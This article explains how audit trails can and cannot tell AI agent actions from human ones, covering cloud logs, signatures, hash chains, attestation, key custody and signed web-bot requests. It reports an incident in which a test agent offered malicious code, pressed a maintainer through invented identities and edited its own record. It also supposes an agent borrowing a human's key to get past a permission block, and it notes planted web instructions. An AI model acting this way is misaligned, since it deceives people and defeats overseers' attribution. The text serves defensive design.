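# Telling AI actions from human ones in audit trails: cryptographic origin markers and their limits

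## What audit trails record and what "AI-originated" means

An audit trail is a record of actions in a computer system, kept so that others can later establish who did what. Companies, banks and hospitals consult these records when money goes missing or a file leaks. Readers could long assume that a user name in an entry meant the user, or at most a script the user had written, had acted. That assumption is no longer safe because AI agents often work through the account of the person who started them. An agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, accounts or interfaces. Researchers, standards bodies and cloud companies have proposed cryptographic methods for distinguishing AI actions from human ones, from separate keys for agents to chips that sign statements about the code they run. Each method proves something narrower than "a human did this" or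 "an AI did this", and each depends on assumptions about who can access which keys.

Suppose Alice, an engineer, runs an agent on her laptop under her own cloud account. The agent has no credentials of its own and uses the access key her employer issued to her. A storage bucket, a named container for files in the cloud, is deleted, and the log entry lists Alice as the user.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider, keeps a log called CloudTrail. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* describes the part of each entry that identifies the requester. Its first sample entry gives an account number, the user name "Alice" and the identity type "IAMUser", which means that the request was made with the credentials of a user in AWS's access-management system. Another field can hold the identifier of the access key that signed the request. The main list of identity types has ten values, including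 the account's root credentials, a temporary role, another AWS account, an AWS service and "Unknown", but none of them stands for an AI agent or a human being.

The remaining fields are of limited help. One shows whether the user also authenticated with a second device, but it would show the same for an agent that picks up Alice's session afterwards. The log also records the network address and the name of the client program, which are the same for Alice and for an agent on her laptop that calls the usual command-line tool. A newer field gives the account number of an outside company that acts with temporary delegated access, but it would be empty here because Alice's agent holds her key. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, a page of advice to customers, lists the reuse of human credentials by agents as a mistake that makes agent and human actions impossible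 to tell apart in audit logs, and rates the risk as high.

### Four roles in one action

Whether the deletion was "AI-originated" depends on what "origin" means, because the word covers four roles that different parties can fill. Somebody or something composed the exact command, including the bucket's name. Somebody decided on the action or approved it. Somebody's key signed the request. Some software executed the action by sending the signed request to the cloud service. The table gives six ways the bucket could have been deleted.

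| What happened | Composed the command | Decided | Key that signed | Software that sent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice types the deletion into a terminal | Alice | Alice | Alice's | Command-line tool |
| The agent proposes the deletion and Alice clicks "approve" | Model | Alice | Alice's | Agent |
| Alice asks for lower storage costs and the agent deletes the bucket without asking | Model | Model, within Alice's task | Alice's | Agent |
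| Alice copies a command out of a chat window and runs it | Model | Alice | Alice's | Command-line tool |
| Alice dictates the exact command to the agent | Alice | Alice | Alice's | Agent |
| The model drafts a change, Alice's manager Bob approves it, and a server applies it with a key issued to Alice | Model | Bob | Alice's | Deployment program |

All six cases leave an entry with Alice's name on it, and in the case with Bob each role belongs to a different party. People will disagree about which cases count as "AI-originated". When Alice clicks "approve", she decides to run a command that the AI wrote. How much of a decision that is depends on whether she read the command or just clicked, as she had forty times that day. An origin marker is any data attached to an action or output that identifies its source as human or AI. Unless the marker also specifies which role it describes, two honest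 readers can draw opposite conclusions from it.

The copied command poses a different problem. It is a relay, meaning that a person passes on a model's output as her own action. The cloud provider cannot distinguish it from a deletion Alice typed herself, because the only difference arose in another window before the request existed.

Some proposals begin by sorting the parties. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, set up a formal identity model in which the entities of any domain d, say a trading platform, fall into two sets, users and AI agents:

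E_d = E_d^u ∪ E_d^AI, with E_d^u ∩ E_d^AI = ∅

The second condition means that no entity belongs to both sets. A system needs a division like this to ask people for proof of a living body and agents for proof about their model. However, this division of entities does not carry over to actions. Alice and her agent are separate entities, but the deletion that one proposed and the other approved belongs to both. Ramil and colleagues avoid much of this problem by limiting their model to agents above a certain level of autonomy, whose actions do not wait for a human's authorisation.

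The same question arises in liability law. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish "thin" identification, which ties an AI's action to a human principal, from "thick" identification, which establishes which AI acted. In their opening story, set in 2030, a household's agents improve its internet connection by quietly using a defence contractor's network. The trail leads to an agent that had called itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" and authorised the routing, but nobody claims it. Alice's log has the opposite defect. It leads straight to a human, so thin identification succeeds almost by accident, but it contains no sign that an AI took part. An employer can use it to find out whom to call, but not to choose between retraining Alice and switching off the agent.

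### Two ways for the record to be wrong

A log can record an AI's action as a human's, or a human's action as an AI's. The first error can happen without bad intent, since Alice's log records her agent's actions as hers by default. But some parties gain from it. An operator may want a thousand automated accounts to pass for a thousand customers, and an agent may get further with its task if the people it deals with think it is human.

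The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, came across such an agent in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber-security exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the most serious sequence, an agent offered malicious code to an open-source project and used several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026), one invented account claimed to have reviewed the code and found it clean, and another thanked it for the independent review.

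The conditions were unusual in that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its bounds. AISI found no resulting harm, and it cannot yet tell to what extent the agent believed the situation was fictional. The case shows that an agent can do this without being told to, but it provides little evidence of how often one would in ordinary use. The project's public record correctly showed which account posted each comment, but one agent was behind several accounts that looked like separate people. AISI discovered this through unusual data transfers leaving its own test systems.

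Finding out whose software carried out an intrusion can take time, even after the intrusion is public. According to an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI linked its own agents to it on 20 July. The article cites shared service accounts and borrowed user tokens (temporary credentials that stand in for a login) as obstacles to attribution.

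The second error lets a person blame an AI agent for their own action. Suppose Alice deletes a storage bucket by hand, whether by mistake or out of spite, and tells her employer that the agent did it. The log contains nothing that would disprove her claim. Ramil and colleagues list a related threat, repudiation, in which an owner denies responsibility for something an autonomous agent did. In that case the agent really did act, whereas Alice is lying about who acted.

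A defence against one error does not automatically prevent the other. To rule out AI actions recorded as human, the agent must be unable to use any key that counts as Alice's. To rule out human actions recorded as AI, Alice must be unable to use any key that counts as the agent's, which is an unusual restriction to place on the laptop's owner. Both require exclusive control, meaning that only one party, either the human or the agent, can cause a given key to sign. Actions with no marker allow the same errors. If the auditor treats them as human, an agent can pass as human by omitting its marker, and if the auditor treats them as AI, Alice can omit hers so that the agent is blamed.

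### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Nearly every proposal uses the same few cryptographic tools. One is the hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used function SHA-256 produces hashes of 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. A hash can therefore identify a file too large to compare by eye, such as the weights of an AI model. Ramil and colleagues include a hash of the model among an agent's attributes and point out that two agents started from the same release will share it, so an investigator can use it to identify the release involved but not which of the agents running it was responsible.

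A digital signature involves two linked numbers. The signing key sk stays secret, and the public key pk goes to anyone who wants it. To sign a message m, a program computes σ = Sign(sk, m). Anyone can then compute Verify(pk, m, σ), which returns "true" if σ came from that signing key and exactly that message, and in practice only then. Change a letter of m and the check fails. A signature is unforgeable in the sense that nobody can, in practice, produce one without use of the signing key. In the words of Ramil and colleagues, a successful check proves that the agent "possesses the private key" bound to its identifier. Strictly it proves a little less, namely that something caused that key to sign. If Alice and her agent can both use the key, their signatures on the same message are equally valid, and the mathematics offers no way to sort them. (Ordinary requests to AWS use a related method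 in which AWS shares the secret with the customer. AWS can check such a request and an outside auditor cannot, but the difficulty over who used the key is the same.)

A public key is just a number, so a stranger who receives one needs some reason to connect it with Alice. A certificate, which is a statement signed by an issuer that the key belongs to a particular party, provides that reason. The stranger must then have a reason to believe the issuer, whose own key may rest on another certificate, and so on. The chain ends at a public key that the checker has stored in advance, together with data that limits what the key's holder has authority over. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues from the internet standards body IETF, calls this a trust anchor. A certificate can be no more reliable than the issuer's own checks. Even if Alice's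 employer examined her passport before issuing one, the certificate would only establish whose key it was on the day of issue. The employer could also issue a certificate to "Alice's agent", and whether that label stayed true would depend on who had access to the key.

### Logs that reveal tampering

A hash-chained log protects entries against later changes. Each entry goes into the log with a hash that also covers the hash before it. If e₁, e₂, e₃ are the entries, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, then

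h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂), h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃),

and so on. Suppose e₂ records the deletion, and somebody later replaces Alice's name in it with Bob's. Then h₂ comes out different, which changes h₃ and every hash after it. Anyone who has kept a copy of the latest hash can recompute the chain and see that it no longer matches.

That copy must be stored where the log's keeper cannot reach it. A keeper who controls everything can alter an entry and recompute all the later hashes, or delete the last hundred entries, and the log will still be consistent. Careful operators therefore publish the latest hash at intervals or deposit it with an outsider. Such a log is usually called tamper-evident. The chain does not prevent changes, and it reveals them only to someone who checks.

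These measures protect an entry after it is written, but they don't make it true. If the cloud service records "Alice" for a deletion that her agent chose and carried out, the hash chain will preserve that name. The logging service's signature shows only that the entry came from that service. In the AISI case, the institute found that the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless after somebody publicly challenged its code. A hash-chained record would have exposed that edit if the latest hash had been stored securely, but it would also have preserved the invented reviewer's comment under that reviewer's name.

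### Keys in hardware and remote attestation

If a signing key is stored in a file, any program that can read the file can copy the key. A chip can prevent this by generating the key internally, signing the data it receives, and having no command that releases the key. Sealed hardware, technically called a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a chip that runs whole programs. An outsider can verify the programs' code, and the hardware is designed to keep their secrets hidden even from the chip's owner. This matters because, as Birkholz and colleagues explain, an owner who could extract a device's keys could in many cases also forge statements about the device. Their examples are mobile phones and the small authenticators people use to log in.

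The protection ranges from an operating system that only keeps programs apart to a chip that withstands an attacker who opens it up, disturbs its power supply or infers secrets from its power consumption. It also depends on how the device is manufactured. If the maker generates keys elsewhere and copies them onto the devices, each key must exist in unencrypted form at some point, and Birkholz and colleagues note that its safety may then depend mainly on physical security. Generating the key on the device removes most of that risk. The maker must still certify the right public key, because an attacker who substitutes his own gets a genuine certificate for it.

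If Alice's key is stored in hardware, her agent cannot copy it to another machine. But the agent can still get signatures from the chip while it runs on her laptop, unless the chip requires something only Alice can supply before signing.

An attestation is a signed statement, usually rooted in a hardware maker's key, about what code ran or what a device checked. Remote attestation delivers such a statement to somebody elsewhere on the network. Suppose Alice's employer decides to accept deletions only from an approved agent program in sealed hardware. In the scheme of Birkholz and colleagues it could work like this:

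1. Beforehand, the chip maker equips the chip with a signing key and issues an endorsement, for instance a certificate for the matching public key. The publisher of the agent program supplies reference values, such as the hashes of approved versions.
2. When the agent asks to delete a bucket, a server called the verifier sends the chip a nonce, an unpredictable number for one use only.
3. A protected part of the chip, the attesting environment, measures the agent program, typically by hashing its code.
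4. The attesting environment signs the measurement together with the nonce. The result is the evidence.
5. The verifier checks the signature with the help of the endorsement, compares the nonce with the one it sent, and compares the measurement with the reference values.
6. The verifier signs a result and passes it on to the relying party, here the storage service, which applies its own rules and allows or refuses the deletion.

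The component that takes the measurements could itself be corrupt, so devices often measure in layers. Code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the machine, that program measures the core of the operating system, and the core can then measure an application. Each program is measured before it starts. Nothing measures the first component, called the root of trust, so the verifier must trust the manufacturer that it is sound.

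The nonce stops anyone from replaying old evidence, because the chip must have signed the evidence after the verifier chose the number. It does not show when the device took the measurements, which may have been at start-up, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that the device's state can change immediately after it produces the evidence. For the missing bucket, successful attestation would show that a genuine chip had measured an approved agent program, but not where the instruction came from. The evidence is the same whether Alice types "delete the bucket" into that program or the model arrives at the deletion by itself.

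## Separate keys and signature prefixes

The simplest way to fix Alice's log is to give her agent its own signing key, so that each entry is attributed according to which key signed it. A variant keeps a single key and adds a fixed label, such as "AI", to everything the agent signs. Either marker is unforgeable in the cryptographic sense, because an outsider who cannot use the key cannot produce it. But Alice and her agent work on the same laptop, and the marker is reliable only if neither can use the other's key.

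### Unforgeability as a game

Cryptographers define unforgeability through a game between a referee and an adversary:

1. The referee generates a signing key sk and a public key pk, and gives pk to the adversary.
2. The adversary picks a message m₁ and receives a valid signature on it. It then picks m₂, perhaps in the light of the first answer, and continues for as long as its computing time allows.
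3. The adversary hands in a message m* with a signature σ*.
4. The adversary wins if Verify(pk, m*, σ*) returns "true" and m* is not one of the messages from step 2.

A signature scheme is unforgeable if no adversary with realistic computing power wins with more than a negligible probability. This property's full name is existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack (EUF-CMA). "Existential" means that a single forged message is enough to win, even a meaningless one, and "chosen-message" refers to step 2. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a proposed set of security protocols for agents, assumes that Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, has this property. *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)* (Josefsson and Liusvaara, 2017) puts the strength of Ed25519 at around 128 bits, so an attacker would need roughly 2¹²⁸ operations, but says that a sufficiently large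 quantum computer would break it.

This is a strong guarantee against outsiders. Bob could collect a million of Alice's signed requests, and even choose their wording, and still be unable to forge her signature on a new one. But an agent that can call Alice's signing program needs only step 2. It submits "delete the bucket" and receives a genuine signature, which the rules do not count as a forgery because the program signed that message with Alice's key.

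The game also doesn't cover copies. Anyone who has recorded a signed request can send it again, so signed requests need a serial number or a nonce. In some schemes, someone without the private key can turn a valid signature into a different valid one on the same message, which could make one deletion look like two in a log that counts signatures. Josefsson and Liusvaara explain that Ed25519 prevents this with an extra check on the size of a number in the signature.

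### Labels inside the signed data

A signature prefix is a fixed label included in the signed data so that a signature made for one purpose is not valid for another. Cryptographers call this domain separation, and three existing standards use it.

Users of Ethereum, a public blockchain, authorise payments with signatures, and some share a wallet that carries out an order once enough of its owners have signed it. *ERC-191* (also published as *EIP-191*) warns that if these orders have no fixed format, someone can submit the data of an ordinary transaction to the shared wallet as an order. To prevent this, it proposes starting the signed data with the byte 0x19. Ethereum encodes a transaction as a single structure, and in that encoding a byte as low as 0x19 is already a complete item. Data that continues after this first byte is therefore one item followed by something else, so the proposal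 argues that it can never be a transaction. When a user signs ordinary text, the wallet software puts that byte, the words "Ethereum Signed Message:" and the length of the text in front of it.

The same proposal gives an example where labeling a signature with its purpose would not be enough. A, B and C share wallet X, while A, B and D share wallet Y, and each wallet requires two signatures. If A and B sign an order for X, an attacker can submit it to Y, where it is equally valid. A marker on Alice's requests would have the same weakness if the signed data did not include the service she was addressing.

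TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, uses prefixes to distinguish a server's signatures from a client's. To prove its identity, a server signs a prefix followed by a hash of the messages exchanged so far. According to IETF's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the prefix consists of 64 space characters, the text "TLS 1.3, server CertificateVerify" and a zero byte. If the client signs, the text contains "client" instead of "server". In earlier versions, an attacker could choose the first 32 bytes of the data a server signed and might have used the signature in another protocol, so version 1.3 fills that position with the spaces.

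Ed25519 offers a variant with the label built into the mathematics. Let B be a fixed point on an elliptic curve, s the secret number derived from the signing key, and A = [s]B the public key, where [s]B means B added to itself s times. The signer derives a number r from the key and the message, computes the point R = [r]B, and then

h = SHA-512(D ‖ R ‖ A ‖ m)
S = r + h·s (mod L),

where L is a fixed prime. The signature is the pair (R, S). The checker recomputes h and tests whether [S]B = R + [h]A. (The standard multiplies both sides by 8, which makes no difference here.) In plain Ed25519, D is empty. In the variant Ed25519ctx, D consists of a 32-byte constant, a flag, one byte for the length of the label, and the label itself, which can therefore have at most 255 bytes. If Alice's program signs with the label "human-action" and the checker expects "agent-action", the checker gets a different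 h and the test fails. The constant also separates the variant from plain Ed25519. There the hashed data always starts with a valid curve point, and Josefsson and Liusvaara report that the designers chose a constant that is not one.

These formats spend bytes on lengths and separators for a reason. Suppose a careless designer simply joins the name of the actor to the name of the bucket to be deleted. Alice's label is "alice", her agent's is "alicebot", and the agent deletes a bucket called "logs". The signed data is

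"alicebot" ‖ "logs" = "alicebotlogs" = "alice" ‖ "botlogs",

so the agent's signature is equally valid as an order from Alice to delete a bucket called "botlogs". Nobody has broken the signature scheme. A length in front of each label would remove the ambiguity, as in Ed25519ctx, and so would a separator that never occurs in a label, like the zero byte in TLS.

To sign message m under label ℓ, a key signs the bytes enc(ℓ, m). The encoding is unambiguous if enc(ℓ, m) = enc(ℓ′, m′) only when ℓ = ℓ′ and m = m′. With such an encoding, a key that has signed only under the label "human" has never signed enc("agent", m). Anyone who turns its signatures into a valid signature on those bytes wins the unforgeability game, so moving a signature from one label to another is as hard as forging one.

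The argument holds only if every use of the key carries a label. If another program signs raw data with the same key, an attacker can submit bytes that begin with the right label and get them signed. Josefsson and Liusvaara warn against using labels case by case, because that leads to mistakes. They want the label to be a constant that the protocol specifies and that contains no part of the message. They also point out that the variants with built-in labels have much worse software support than plain Ed25519, which is a good reason to put the label into the message, as TLS does.

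A browser that opens a connection accepts only the server's label, because the other side should be a server. An auditor reading Alice's log can't rule out either label this way, since both "human" and "agent" are plausible, and any program that can use the key can sign under either. The label stops an outsider from changing "agent" to "human" after the signature, but it doesn't stop an agent from writing "human" in the first place. The same is true of the "web-bot-auth" tag, a label of this kind for requests by web bots.

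### Who can use the key

Giving Alice and her agent separate keys removes the choice of label from each signature, because the label now depends on the key. To see what an auditor can conclude, write U(k) for the set of parties that can cause key k to sign. A valid signature under k supports exactly one inference:

valid signature under k ⇒ the party that acted belongs to U(k),

where "acted" means "caused the key to sign". The auditor would like to say more than that. The inference "signed by an AI key, so an AI did it" holds only if U(k_AI) contains no human. The inference "signed by a human key, so a human did it" holds only if U(k_human) contains no agent.

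Cryptography guarantees neither condition, since a signature's validity does not depend on who asked for it. If Alice and her agent sign the same message with the same Ed25519 key, the two signatures are identical, because the signer derives r from the key and the message instead of drawing it at random. U(k) depends on custody, which includes who can read the key file, who knows the password, who administers the machine, and who can restore last month's backup.

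For a log that only needs to record whether a human or an AI acted, these conditions are slightly weaker than exclusive control. If five agents share a key that no human can use, an auditor knows that an AI acted, but not which one. With one human and one AI, the conditions amount to exclusive control, and there are four ways to pair actor and key.

| Who acted | Key that signed | Auditor's conclusion | Correct? | What would rule the case out |
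|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice's | Human | Yes | – |
| Agent | Alice's | Human | No | The agent cannot use Alice's key |
| Alice | Agent's | AI | No | Alice cannot use the agent's key |
| Agent | Agent's | AI | Yes | – |

When Alice types the deletion and her own key signs it, the log is right. (It is right in the same sense if she pasted the command from a chat window, because the table covers only who used the key.)

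Today, an agent working for Alice usually acts with her key. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, notes that an agent's call on a user's behalf is often indistinguishable in logs from the user's own action. Giving the agent its own key does not end this. Suppose that key lacks permission to delete buckets. The agent's first attempt fails, so it searches the laptop for the cause, finds Alice's access key in a configuration file, and tries again with that. The log entry is now more convincing as a record of Alice's own action than it was before, because everyone knows that the company's agents have their own keys.

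Alice needs some intent, but little skill, to act with the agent's key. If the key is in a file in the agent's folder, she can open the file. If a local program guards the key and signs whatever the agent submits, she may be able to send it a request herself. Either method would give her a signed entry to support her story that the agent deleted the bucket.

When an agent signs with its own key, the log correctly attributes the action to the agent. But the entry would look the same if someone else had used that key, so an auditor needs evidence beyond the signature to rule that out.

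Many organisations do not meet even the first requirement, a separate key. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent identities. Another 45.6% ran them on shared API keys (secrets that programs present to a service), and the rest let them inherit human credentials. These figures do not measure how often log entries are wrong, but where agents inherit human credentials, the log will routinely record them as people.

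Defining users and agents as separate classes does not help either. Ramil and colleagues credit this strict separation with preventing users and agents from impersonating each other. However, if Alice signs with the key tied to her agent's identifier, the entry falsely attributes her action to the agent, even though the classes remain separate. Ramil and colleagues exclude both sealed hardware and stolen employee credentials from their model, so the question of who can use a key must be answered outside it.

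A legal system could decide that it doesn't matter whether a human or an AI acted. Arbel and colleagues propose companies run by AIs, each with its own digital certificate. An action would legally count as the company's only if the certificate accompanied it, and could then be traced to the company's human owners. If an owner secretly used the certificate herself, the company would presumably still be bound. This is a sensible way to decide who pays, but it doesn't show whether the owner or the AI acted.

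### Why a missing marker proves nothing

An entry without an AI marker isn't necessarily a human action, because an agent that uses Alice's key leaves no marker. The entry may also come from an ordinary non-AI program, such as a nightly backup script. Such programs are common. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 of them for every human identity, and only some of these belong to agents.

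An action may also be missing from the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) contains a short proof that signatures and hash chains cannot rule this out. If the audited party leaves out an action, its signed entries and any copy of the latest hash held by an outsider are the same as if the action had never happened, so everything still verifies. The paper also cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

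It is therefore easier to prove that an AI acted than to prove that none did. Suppose Alice's employer assures a customer that no AI has touched the customer's files. One entry signed with a key that only the agent can use refutes the claim, but even a hundred thousand correct entries signed with human keys do not establish it, because they don't cover actions outside the log. The employer could establish it only if the storage service itself recorded every request and refused any without a marker, and if agents could not use human keys.

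### Who applies the label

The label can come from the agent, from a signing service outside the model, or from the issuer of a certificate.

*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes separate keys for agents. Each agent has a decentralized identifier, a permanent name linked to a key pair, and can sign critical actions with the private key. This is easy to build, but it relies on the agent being audited to label its own actions. An agent that can read its key can also skip the signature, misdescribe its action, or give the key to someone else. A hidden instruction in a web page it reads may be enough to cause this.

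Zou and colleagues move the key out of the agent's reach. In their design a component called the kernel generates the key pair and keeps the private key, and the agent's own code can request signatures but never see the key. A central registry checks who developed the agent, what code it consists of and which person operates it, and then signs an identity card:

AIC = Sign_registry(identifier ‖ public key ‖ S_max),

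where S_max is the largest set of permissions the agent may ever have. For every action, the kernel signs an entry with the agent's identifier, the type of action, its parameters and result, the time, and the hash of the previous entry. An auditor needs only the registry's public key to check the card, and the card to check the entries.

Under this arrangement, an attacker who takes over the model through a planted instruction cannot steal the key or rewrite old entries. But Zou and colleagues go further and conclude from a valid signature and a valid card that the named agent performed the recorded action. They state that this conclusion assumes that the registry is honest, that nobody has broken the signature scheme, and that the kernel never signs without authorisation. The conclusion depends most on the last assumption, because even if nobody can copy the key out of the kernel, the agent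 lacks exclusive control of it as long as somebody else can get the kernel to sign.

How far one can trust the kernel also depends on where it stores the key. Zou and colleagues define three levels of storage. The lowest is a file that only one user account can read, which they recommend for development and testing. If that account is Alice's, she can read the key, although she is the person the auditor is asking about. The next level is the operating system's own store for secrets, and the highest is sealed hardware. *InterSAGE* is a position paper that leaves detailed proofs, measurements and deployment experience to later publications, so there is no evidence yet of how well the kernel works in practice.

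*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a similar service that labels records more cautiously. Every request that needs credentials must pass through the service, which writes a record when it signs or refuses a request. It signs these records with its own key, never the agent's. Actions that need no credentials, such as editing a local file, bypass the service, so the agent's software has to report them, and the log labels them "runtime-reported". Readers can therefore distinguish these reports from what the service observed directly. An administrator can still switch the service off, but its regular signed signal then stops, which leaves a provable gap but doesn't show what is missing.

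An issuer can also fix the type of a key in its certificate. Alice's employer would certify one public key as "employee" and the other as "AI agent". TLS has long used a similar restriction. If a certificate lists the permitted uses of its key, the IETF requires that digital signatures be among them before the key may sign the opening exchange. A type in the certificate prevents an agent from relabeling its signatures, because the issuer sets the label and it applies to every signature made with that key. It doesn't protect against an agent that uses a different key, or against Alice if she later copies the agent's key.

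The approaches work better together, and *InterSAGE* combines a registry with a signing service. But the system must still prevent Alice from using the agent's key and the agent from using Alice's. Sealed hardware is the main candidate for protecting the agent's key, while designers use presence checks, such as a touch or a fingerprint, to protect Alice's.

### A log of 10,000 actions

Small failures of key custody can mislabel many log entries. Suppose a log has 10,000 entries, 7,000 caused by humans and 3,000 by agents. If agents use human keys for 10% of their actions and humans use agent keys for 1% of theirs, 370 entries will be signed with the wrong kind of key.

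| | Signed with a human key | Signed with an agent key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human acted | 6,930 | 70 | 7,000 |
| An agent acted | 300 | 2,700 | 3,000 |
| Total | 7,230 | 2,770 | 10,000 |

All 10,000 signatures are valid, but 300 of the 7,230 entries with a human signature (4.1%) and 70 of the 2,770 with an agent's signature (2.5%) are wrong.

In general, let H be the number of human actions and A the number of agent actions, p the share of agent actions signed with human keys, and q the share of human actions signed with agent keys. Then

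share of wrong entries among the human-signed = pA / (pA + (1 − q)H)
share of wrong entries among the agent-signed = qH / (qH + (1 − p)A).

If the employer blocks all human access to the agents' keys, q falls to zero and every agent-signed entry is correct, but the error rate among human-signed entries hardly changes, with 300 of 7,300 (4.1%) still wrong. Likewise, reducing p to zero makes every human-signed entry correct but does not remove the errors among agent-signed entries. If agents have no keys and always use human ones, as Alice's agent did, p is 1 and 30% of the human-signed entries are wrong.

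The error also depends on how much of the work agents do. If the 10% and 1% rates stay the same but agents cause 9,000 of the 10,000 actions, 900 of the 1,890 human-signed entries are wrong, or 48%. A human signature is then little better than a coin toss for telling who acted. This happens because agents make more mistakes in total, and there are fewer genuine human actions to outnumber them. Only 10 of the 8,110 agent-signed entries are wrong.

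These averages may understate the error rate among the entries that an auditor cares about. If the first log contains 50 deletions with human signatures, and 20 of the 300 mislabelled actions are among them, then 40% of those signatures are wrong. People and agents with something to hide have a reason to use the wrong key for such actions. The auditor also cannot work out the 10% and 1% rates from the log, which shows only 7,230 human signatures and 2,770 agent signatures. A company where people took 7,230 actions, agents took 2,770 and every action was signed with the right key would have the same totals.

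## Labels on web requests and code commits

Alice's employer can decide who gets which key on its own systems, but an online shop doesn't control its visitors' computers, and an open-source project doesn't control its contributors'. Both rely on labels that agents, or the people who run them, attach voluntarily. Some labels on web requests are now signed, while most labels on code are plain text.

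### How a web bot signs a request

A browser or other program that requests a web page normally sends a line of text called the User-Agent string, which names the program. A shop can search its logs for a bot's name, but anyone can send the same name. An agent built on Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome browser, may also present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly. Some sites check the sender's network address against a list that the bot's operator publishes, but cloud companies rent the same addresses to many customers.

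Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose that bots sign their requests instead. Their scheme, Web Bot Auth, builds on HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), an IETF standard for signing selected parts of a web request. The rest is left unsigned because the servers that relay a request may legitimately change it.

Suppose a company at agent.example runs a shopping agent, which visits a shop at shop.example:

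1. The company generates a key pair and publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed location on agent.example.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software assembles the data to sign, which includes the shop's address and the address of the directory.
3. The software signs this data and adds three headers (lines of information that accompany a request). One holds the signature, another lists what it covers, and the third points to the directory.
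4. The shop looks for the tag "web-bot-auth" and may ignore signatures without it. If it doesn't yet have the key, it can fetch the directory over an encrypted connection, which shows that the host agent.example served that key.
5. The shop checks the signature and the expiry time. It can then log the request under the directory's address and apply its own rules for that bot.

In simplified form, the signed data looks like this:

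```
authority:        shop.example
signature-agent:  agent.example
parameters:       created, expires, keyid, tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The "keyid" is a hash of the public key. The signature covers the tag, which is one of its parameters, so the shop can tell a bot's label from a signature made for some other purpose.

In step 4, the shop must record which directory each key came from. Suppose an attacker publishes a key at evil.example and visits the shop once, so that the shop stores the key. On his next visit he signs with the same key but names agent.example as his directory. A shop that looks up keys by "keyid" alone would accept the signature and attribute the request to agent.example. The company could not stop this by changing its keys, because the shop would never fetch its directory. Meunier and Major therefore require shops to look up the directory address and the key as a pair.

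### What the shop's log can prove

The minimum version of the signature covers the website's address but not the page requested, the type of request or its content. For example, anyone who obtains a signed request to view a kettle in an online shop could attach the signature to an order for fifty kettles from the same shop, until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours, and advise agents that want a narrower signature to include the page and the type of request. Covering the content requires an additional hash, which they don't make compulsory because most automated requests only fetch pages, and for the rest, agents would have to finish computing the hash before sending any content.

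This matters for an audit trail because the shop holds the signature. If the agent's operator denies that the agent ordered fifty kettles, the shop can produce a valid signature, but the shop could have taken it from the agent's request to view a kettle. An auditor could rule this out only if the signature covered the order.

Even a signature over the whole order would identify only a key that agent.example published, not who used it. Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to individual people, for privacy reasons, so the shop learns which service sent the request but not that Alice was the customer. Their scheme also includes no proof that she authorised the purchase. The tag doesn't show that the sender is an AI, since search-engine crawlers and automated tests can use it too. Of the four roles in an action, it describes the software that sent the request.

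An operator can abandon its address and start again under a new one. Meunier and Major accept this because the protocol is meant for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". They also warn websites that a missing signature is no evidence about the sender.

### How many agents sign

Meunier (2025), of the network company Cloudflare, presented two forerunners of the proposal to the IETF's web-protocol group in May 2025. By September 2026 Meunier and Major had merged them, and an IETF working group had adopted the result. The merged proposal is still a draft, but several companies have implemented versions of it. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which uses a browser on OpenAI's servers, has signed its requests since 2025. Browserbase and Anchor Browser, which rent remote browsers to agents, were among the first services on Cloudflare's list of signed agents. AWS offers signing for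 a similar remote browser, and Google has described its own use as experimental.

Figures on how much agent traffic carries a verified identity come mainly from companies with a commercial interest, such as Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports Arkose's own figures for the third quarter of 2026, in which 97.7% of the agent sessions it classified as legitimate had no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. Arkose decided which sessions came from agents and which of those were legitimate, so the figure excludes any agent it mistook for a person. The figure also covers only the traffic Arkose sees, which may differ from the web as a whole.

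Still, these figures may explain why few shops require a label. Arkose classified 77.4% of all agent sessions as legitimate. If 97.7% of those had no verified disclosure, a shop that turned away every undisclosed agent to exclude the illegitimate ones would also lose legitimate sessions making up about 76% of its agent traffic. The legitimate sessions left would make up less than 2% of that traffic.

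### Amazon and Perplexity

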